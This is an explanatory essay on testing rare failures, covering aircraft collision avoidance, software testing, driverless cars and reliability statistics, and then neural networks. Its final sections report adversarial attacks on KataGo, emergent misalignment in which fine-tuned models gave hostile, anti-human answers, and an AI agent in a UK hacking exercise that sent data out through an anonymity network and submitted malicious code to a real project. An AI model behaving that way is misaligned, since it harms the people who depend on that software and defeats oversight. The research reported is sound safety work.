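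One tenth is a compromise, because a smaller fraction requires fewer stages but more samples in each. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the range engineers choose from.

### When near misses point the wrong way

Subset simulation assumes that the conditions closest to failure in its early stages lead towards the real failures, but Breitung constructed examples in which they don't. In one, a system fails if either of two components fails, and the second is much more likely to fail. Breitung changed the limit-state function so that the second component's score hardly moved under ordinary conditions and dropped only close to failure. The failure region stayed the same, but the samples now moved towards failures of the first component. The method estimated the probability of failure at 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, while the true value was about 3.17 ×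 10⁻⁵, or 110 times as high.

Another example had four separate failure regions. Of 50 runs of the method, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung used only 500 samples per stage and concedes that more would give the right answer, but he objects that an engineer can't tell from the results when more are necessary.

Supporters of subset simulation present its treatment of the system as a black box as an advantage. Breitung considers this its main weakness, and would rather have engineers locate the most likely points of failure and study the shape of the boundary around them. But he admits that this search also has to start from several places to find every such point. The OpenTURNS documentation is more favourable and lists the ability to handle several failure regions among the method's strengths. It also acknowledges that counterexamples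 exist, and recommends using any insight into the system's physical behaviour to avoid large errors. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers sometimes want examples of failure more than they want its probability. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. While developing a new system called ACAS X, engineers wanted to know how it could still fail. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

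Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that they first published in 2015. A simulator flies two aircraft towards each other, and a search program chooses the disturbances, which in this case are the pilots' own manoeuvres. The program learns by trial and error to get a high score, according to three rules:

- A flight that ends in a near-collision earns a fixed reward.
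- A flight that ends safely loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
- Every manoeuvre adds the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely manoeuvres lower the score.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the flight with the best score is the most likely one that ends in a near-collision. Without the third rule, the program could make one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, which would reveal little about the avoidance system.

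The testers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read or reset its internal state. So they had the search program choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search program could return to a promising point in a flight by replaying it from the start.

Lee and colleagues' search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the instruction to climb reached the aircraft that was now below. The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate.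 The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, so finding it was good evidence that the search could find real problems.

### Finding failures does not give their rate

The 18% measures how well the search worked, not how often ACAS X fails, because the program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near-collisions. Lee and colleagues also report ordinary simulations of a later prototype. In nearly six million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, the estimated chance of a near-collision was about 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower than in the search.

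Even that number applies only to one mix of encounters. The same prototype had a rate of 1.9% on another set of simulated encounters. By contrast, a single example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

An unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper limit on the rate either. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it. Statistical methods can calculate what a run of random tests without failures proves, but that calculation doesn't apply to tests chosen by a search program.

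A search can still help compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for flights in which only one of them failed. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. Ordinary sampling also favoured ACAS X, but the search revealed that its later warnings could do harm when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

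The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers built models of air traffic from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. These models are a good basis for predicting how aircraft usually fly, but in the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, every pilot obeyed the collision avoidance system perfectly after a short delay. A search in that simulator could not find an accident like the one over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when two aircraft collided after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

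### The shapes of software failures

The inputs that make a program fail often cluster together, although they could in principle be scattered anywhere, since changing a single bit of input can turn success into failure. In 1988 Paul Ammann and John Knight plotted slices of the input space around known faults in programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They found connected areas of failure that varied widely in size and shape. They also saw that this could help a program recover from a failure, because a slightly altered version of the failing input may fall outside the area and give a correct answer.

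In 1996, Chan and colleagues distinguished three patterns of failure-causing inputs. A block is a compact area, such as all cases where two inputs each fall within a certain range. A strip is a narrow band. For example, a program that checks whether x + y is above 10, when the limit should be 11, fails only between the lines x + y = 10 and x + y = 11. A point pattern consists of isolated inputs or very small groups of them.

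The pattern of failures determines which tests will work. Suppose a program has two inputs and fails in a block one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the input space, or 1% of its area. A 10-by-10 grid of evenly spaced tests is certain to hit the block, while 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time. If the program still fails on 1% of inputs but they are scattered as isolated points, the grid has no such advantage. Blocks also become harder to find as the number of inputs grows. Finding a block one tenth as wide as the input space in each direction takes a grid of 100 tests with two inputs, but ten billion with ten.

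Most software failures depend on only a few inputs at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures they studied in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. None of the failures needed more than six conditions.

Combinatorial testing takes advantage of this by covering every combination of values within each small group of settings, rather than across all settings at once. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values: all off, and the three ways of having exactly two on. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen tests can cover every pair, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. But the four tests for three settings never switch on all three together, so they would miss a failure that needs all three on.

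Engineers learn little from such tests about how often a program fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Both testers did their work correctly, but neither can calculate the accuracy in use without knowing the mix of animals the classifier will see.

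### Learning rules for failure

Engineers can also have a program map these conditions as rules. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) does this for 16 requirements, 15 for aircraft and control software and one for a system that manages network traffic. The method needs a score for how clearly each test passed or failed. It uses half of its testing budget on an initial set of tests, then trains statistical models that need little computing power to predict the score of further tests. If a prediction is clear enough, the method uses it in place of a real test. Otherwise, it runs the system. A second program then turns all the results into simple if-then rules.

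On new random inputs, the rules correctly predicted whether an input would pass or fail 83% of the time on average, compared with 72% for rules learned from random tests. They caught 88% of the failures, but 28% of the inputs they predicted would fail passed. Engineers can therefore use them to decide where to look for failures, but not to certify that a particular input is safe.

Jodat and colleagues wanted rules for identifying tests that fail only because their inputs are unreasonable, so that engineers could stop wasting time on them. One rule for the autopilot predicted, correctly but unsurprisingly, that the aircraft would not reach its target altitude if the nose pointed steeply down and the throttle was nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described such inputs.

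A more useful rule predicted poor service in the network system when three classes of traffic together exceeded 75% of their combined limit. An engineer with more than 25 years of experience said that he couldn't have worked this out from his existing tests. The rule prompted a look at the source code, which explained the pattern by confirming that those three classes had priority over the others. Black-box testing found the rule only because the testers had guessed well about what to measure, trying sums of different traffic classes as well as the individual amounts.

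The study provides little evidence about rare failures. Jodat and colleagues left out six of the eleven aircraft and control models in their benchmark because the requirements either never failed in testing or always did. A program can't learn the boundary between passing and failing from examples that all pass or all fail.

### What makes a map reliable

These methods differ greatly, but they depend on largely the same properties of the system. Whether neural networks have those properties is a separate question.

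- The failures form connected regions. A failed test then tells engineers something about the inputs around it, and a passed test does too. With isolated points, each test is evidence about little more than itself. Several separate regions are also a problem, as in Breitung's example with four.
- Only a few dimensions matter. Zuev's method gave good estimates for a problem with 1,000 inputs, but failure in that problem depended only on their sum, so the samples had to move in just one direction. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's finding allows a similar shortcut for software.
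- The system gets worse gradually before it fails. Subset simulation needs a score that ranks the safe runs, and adaptive stress testing works much faster with one. If a system performs perfectly up to the moment it fails, the search has nothing to follow and is little better than guessing.
- The system stays the same. A map describes the version that engineers tested, and Lee and colleagues tested two different prototypes of ACAS X within one project. A small repair can move a boundary or create a new failure region, so engineers have to repeat at least some of the tests after each change.
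- The testers can tell a right output from a wrong one. This is easy with a broken bar or two aircraft 400 feet apart. It is much harder when a program computes something that nobody knows in advance, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Wiesbrock notes that testers often deal with it by checking relations between outputs. For instance, a route planner should normally find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A if every road is open in both directions. A program can pass such a check and still be wrong both times.

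## How much can a clean test record prove?

A system that never fails in thousands of tests under realistic conditions may still have a failure rate above zero, because a system that fails rarely would often pass them all. If engineers drew the tests at random from the operational profile, they can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials, for example, has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. Engineers who see 3,000 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below p, they need about this many failure-free trials:

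n ≈ ln(1/α)/p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The formula also works for hours or miles. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that a critical aircraft system fail less than once per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years if only one copy is running. The requirement is reasonable, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

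If the system fails once during the test, engineers can still reach the same conclusion, but they need about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. With two failures, they need about 6.3/p.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars were released for general use.

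Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven a total of 270 million miles. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it does not settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

It can be difficult to decide which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes regardless of fault, so by that measure the death counts even if the Waymo could not have avoided it. Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and counting two raises it to about 580 million.

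The national death rate is also a poor benchmark. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary from place to place, and the cities it serves get little snow. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Waymo has expanded into new areas, and developers of driverless cars routinely update their software, so some of the 270 million miles are evidence about older versions on different roads.

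The record is much stronger evidence about more common crashes. In 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.71 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, although a mismatch between the two datasets could explain part of it. By September the company was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

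An independent study also found that the cars did better than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

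The mileage also helps predict where crashes will happen. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. However, Waymo collected this evidence by running a taxi service, so it exposed its passengers and other road users to the risk while measuring it.

### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Developers usually fix the faults they find, which lowers the failure rate, so they might hope to extrapolate the improvement instead of waiting for billions of clean hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long this approach would take.

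Software does not wear out, so the randomness in its failures comes from the inputs that happen to reach its faults. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the rate and extended it to their target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. By this estimate, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. That this equals the earlier figure for a clean record is a coincidence. The estimate assumes that the same trend continues far beyond the data.

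Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, developers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large programs, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and most models of debugging don't include this possibility.

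Testing is more practical for a program that acts rarely but runs quickly. A flight controller may process ten inputs a second, and at that rate Butler and Finelli's target takes more than a million years to test. If a program received only one input a day and testers could check each one in a tenth of a second, the same target would take about 16 months. Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more tests. They add that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs does so correctly.

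### Even odds of lasting as long again

The zero-failure bound gives a limit on the failure rate, but people who depend on a system usually want to know how likely it is to keep working. A Bayesian calculation can estimate that probability. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the test record likely.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over all rates gives

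P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To give a system an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failing. The same density also gives the zero-failure bound, because the probability that the rate is above p is e^(−pt₀).

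Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about a system before testing it. They therefore ask how confident an engineer must be before a 1,000-hour test to conclude from a clean result that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must start at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points. A system with a typical life of 100,000 hours would also pass this test more than 99% of the time, so passing does little to distinguish it from one that lasts a million.

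### What prior evidence can add

A prior can draw on the developer's track record. Suppose a company has built n systems with the same method and all met their reliability target. If the observer starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system also meets the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this may be optimistic, because the new system is never quite like the old ones.

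Experts can rarely state a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who states only a claim and their confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case consistent with this statement, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be just over 1%, almost all of it from the expert's doubt.

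Conservative Bayesian inference combines this kind of partial belief with test results. Engineers state only what they can defend, and then let the mathematics choose the least favourable prior that fits. For example, they might defend a probability θ that a program is free of any fault that could cause the failure. If it does have such a fault, let x be the chance that it survives a period as long as the test. Once the program has passed, the probability that it survives another period of the same length is

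[θ + (1 − θ)x²]/[θ + (1 − θ)x]

The engineers don't know x, so they use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one would hardly matter in the next period, so the worst case lies in between. If θ is 50%, the program has at least an 83% chance of surviving as long again, and if θ is 90%, at least 97%. If the engineers knew nothing about the program before the test, the chance would be 50%.

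The difficulty is justifying θ. One way to do this is with mathematical proofs about the program, but in their 2011 article Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

For a system that contains a neural network, tests of the network can supply some of the prior. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a method for image classifiers and similar networks. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the network misclassifies inputs in each cell, and weights these error rates by how often inputs from each cell will occur in use. They say that studies that assess whole vehicles from operating data usually ignore such knowledge about the vehicles' learned components.

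Treating a vehicle as a black box also hides differences between driving conditions. Suppose a car has driven a million miles without a crash, 10% of them in rain. The zero-failure bound is 3 crashes per million miles overall, but 30 per million for the 100,000 wet miles. In a city where half the driving is in rain, the true rate could be 15 per million, five times the overall bound, and still be consistent with the record. A more sophisticated prior for the overall rate would not solve this, because the assessment has to keep the conditions separate.

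*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to language models. It estimates reliability separately for each type of task, such as Python or C++ programming, and combines the estimates according to how often users ask for each. It also replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates. Suppose one expert's prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in 100 tests, and another's is equivalent to one in 10,000. After 1,000 clean tests, their estimated failure rates are one in 1,100 and one in 11,000. The tests have reduced a hundredfold disagreement to a tenfold one, and reporting only one estimate would hide the disagreement that remains. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover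 AI agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Most test records are not perfectly clean. If testers sort the failures they see into kinds, they can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

P(next test shows a new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of tests)

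It works because, if any given test in the record had been the last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown that kind. The share of tests that showed a kind of failure seen in no other test is therefore a natural estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new one.

Suppose testers run a system 10,000 times, and 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once each. The chance that the next test produces a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the testers should expect roughly one new kind in the next 1,000 tests. This estimate is rough because chance alone could easily have made the count 9 or 15.

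Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't recorded. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The "species" can be crashes or paths through the code, and the estimate helps testers decide when to stop. If a tool runs 1,000 tests a second and each test has a one in ten million chance of finding a new species, testers can expect to wait nearly three hours for the next one.

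The estimate assumes testers draw every test independently from the same distribution. Many fuzzing tools violate this assumption by concentrating on inputs similar to those that recently produced new behavior. The result also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds. It covers only a short period ahead, so forecasts for deployments much larger than the test need other methods.

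Above all, the estimate doesn't show what the new kind of failure will be. The 0.12% could consist of 12 unseen kinds that each occur once in 10,000 tests, or 1,200 that each occur once in a million. The estimate also doesn't show how severe they are. In a lift's test record, a new way for the doors to jam would count as one new kind, and so would the car crashing into the roof of the shaft.

### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

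Airliners fly without billions of hours of software testing. The requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours officially excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation's software standard, DO-178, whose writers looked for ways to estimate the probability of such faults and concluded that no existing method was trustworthy enough for certifying an aircraft. A later version of the standard gives a similar reason for offering no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

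The standard instead controls how developers produce the software. They must write down every requirement, trace each one to the code and to tests, and document their reviews and changes. The rules are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys a brake only when the wheels are on the ground and the thrust is low, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. This is not black-box testing, because testers need the source code to design the tests.

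In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini summed up the approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that a system meets it, accepting a method that is not good enough. In 2011 they wrote that some people considered this a caricature. Supporters of the standard have used the same argument to defend it, reasoning that regulators were right not to demand a number nobody can demonstrate. Other engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of development practices still means judging which would make accidents less frequent, and that this is a question about probability. They also say there is little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

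Some complex products have nevertheless turned out to be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Careful development may therefore make a system more reliable than tests can confirm in advance, but engineers find this out only after years of use.

Another solution is to require less reliability from each program. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers could not assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can demonstrate that figure with about 30,000 failure-free random demands. A plant that needs more protection must have a second, separate safety system. If their failures are independent, two such systems would fail together only once in 100 million demands.

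### When backups fail together

Engineers can often reasonably assume that parts that wear out will fail independently, as long as the parts have separate housings and power supplies. The assumption fails completely for two copies of one program, since both contain the same faults. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers therefore proposed having separate teams write different programs from the same specification and choosing each output by a vote among the programs.

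Butler and Finelli calculate how much redundancy could help. Suppose a system runs three programs once a second, and each program fails once in a million runs. The system fails when at least two of them fail together. If the programs fail independently, the system's chance of failing in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

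In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers debated the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli report that later experiments confirmed its conclusion.

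Programmers can make similar mistakes without communicating. Some inputs are also harder to handle than others, which alone can make failures coincide. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01%, which is 100 times as often as independence would predict. A second program still helps, because the two fail together only a tenth as often as a single program does. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from the experiments that separately written programs improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

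Testing cannot establish that very reliable programs fail independently, because their joint failures are too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not show a single joint failure. Engineers who took that absence as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high.

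## Which assumptions of reliability testing fail for neural networks?

Reliability engineers have begun to apply the classical methods to AI systems, and Pan and colleagues conclude that they can start without any new statistics. However, the terms take on new meanings. In an accelerated test, reworded requests, faulty tools or web pages that contain traps replace heat as the stress. A repair can be a round of retraining. Exposure can be measured in miles, hours of work or tool calls (each time a model operates another program).

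Pan and colleagues analyse road tests in California, where driverless cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode 479 times between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate of these events per mile fell by about 2.1% a month. If the events were independent, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and the fall would be weak evidence of progress. But the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. Allowing for this raises the standard error to 1.6 points, so the fall could easily be chance. The independence assumption failed here, but Pan and colleagues could estimate by how much from the data and correct for it. Other assumptions are much harder to check or correct for.

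### A passed test says little about its neighbours

Engineers can map a failure region when the failures are connected and the system gets worse gradually, because each test is then evidence about similar conditions. Adversarial examples undermine this inference. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong. For instance, a network may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after pixel changes that a person would not notice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even image classifiers that match people in many settings have this weakness.

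Deliberate changes have more effect than random ones largely because the network has so many inputs. One unit of the digit-reading network multiplies 784 brightness values by 784 weights and adds the results. Suppose every weight is either +w or −w, and someone changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by √784 × εw, or 28εw. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up, and the sum moves by 784εw. That is 28 times as far, although each pixel has changed by the same amount as before. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 388.

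Random testing would not find such a change. Suppose the unit fails once the sum has moved by half the maximum, or 392εw. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a random change of the same size moves the sum that far is below e^(−98), which is less than one in 10^42. A tester could try billions of randomly altered copies of the image without seeing a failure, even though some equally small change would cause one. Real networks have several layers and do more than add, so the numbers are only illustrative.

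The failures in this example form a region rather than isolated points, since a larger change in the same direction also gives a wrong answer. That region takes up almost none of the space around the original image. The failure rate in ordinary use may therefore be very low, and the estimate of it sound, even though anyone who searches for failures finds many.

### A Go program that was winning until it lost

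In the board game Go, an attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, so critics can't call the test unnatural, as they can with altered pixels. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays far better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to beat KataGo playing without lookahead by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

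Repeating the attack produced a different strategy. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with a lookahead of 4,096 positions per move, at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

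People can copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the later experiments, reports that amateurs can do it too. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

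Subset simulation needs a score that worsens as a failure approaches. KataGo estimates its chance of winning after each move, but using this estimate as the score would have given the search almost no guidance toward KataGo's losses to the ring strategy. The estimate was typically above 99% for most of each lost game, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture.

The researchers instead trained the adversary gradually, first against an early, weak version of KataGo without lookahead, then against stronger versions each time it won often enough. This loosely resembles subset simulation, except that the intermediate steps were weaker versions of the system, which were available only because KataGo's developer publishes its whole training history. A tester with only the finished program at full strength could not have used this method.

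### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring under attack. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against an updated network. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more:

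- More training on ring positions. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the network of December 2023. Another discovered a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against a shallower but still superhuman lookahead. The developer added both attacks to the training, and a further adversary won 56% of games against the network of May 2024.
- Nine rounds of attack and defence. The final network lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence, won 81%.
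- A different type of network. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer, which is built differently. Ring attacks still worked.

The two defences that relied on extra training made attacks harder and protected KataGo against the original adversary. But the networks learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a novice can learn from one explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that rings vary enormously in their size, the groups inside them and the space around them. They are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so it trains on too few to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to rings.

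The fix for early passing held because the researchers wrote it as a rule, which covers every position it describes. The other fixes were examples, and nobody could tell from them how far the network would generalise. Passing is also a much simpler problem than rings, so a programmer might not be able to write such a rule for rings.

### No complete list of failure kinds

The only failure that matters in Go is losing, but a general-purpose language model can fail in far more ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found one by accident while fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of their 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had rarely written insecure code, did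 so more than 80% of the time after this training.

A tester would have expected that, but the model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The rate was 5.9% on a larger set of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), so the figure depends heavily on what testers ask.

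*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

The researchers had wanted to know whether a model trained this way could describe its own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine, the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40. That made them suspicious, so they asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. It gave the hostile answers only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The model might well have passed a safety test made up of dangerous requests.

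Before publishing, Owain Evans's team asked other researchers, who did not know the results, to rate a long list of possible findings by how surprising each would be. Evans said these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the anti-human statements and the mention of Hitler. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes his account alongside people who called the result obvious after seeing it. The survey is better evidence than those later reactions, though it asked researchers to rate surprise, not to forecast what would happen.

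Later experiments produced the effect with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for stricter standards of evidence in this research, found rates of about 5% after training on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular aesthetic tastes.

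A single rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had shifted, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. It also warns that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour on common tests.

### A model that attacked a real project

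Testers can also list a kind of failure and still misjudge when it will occur. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other programs. During the exercises, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. One agent had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project.

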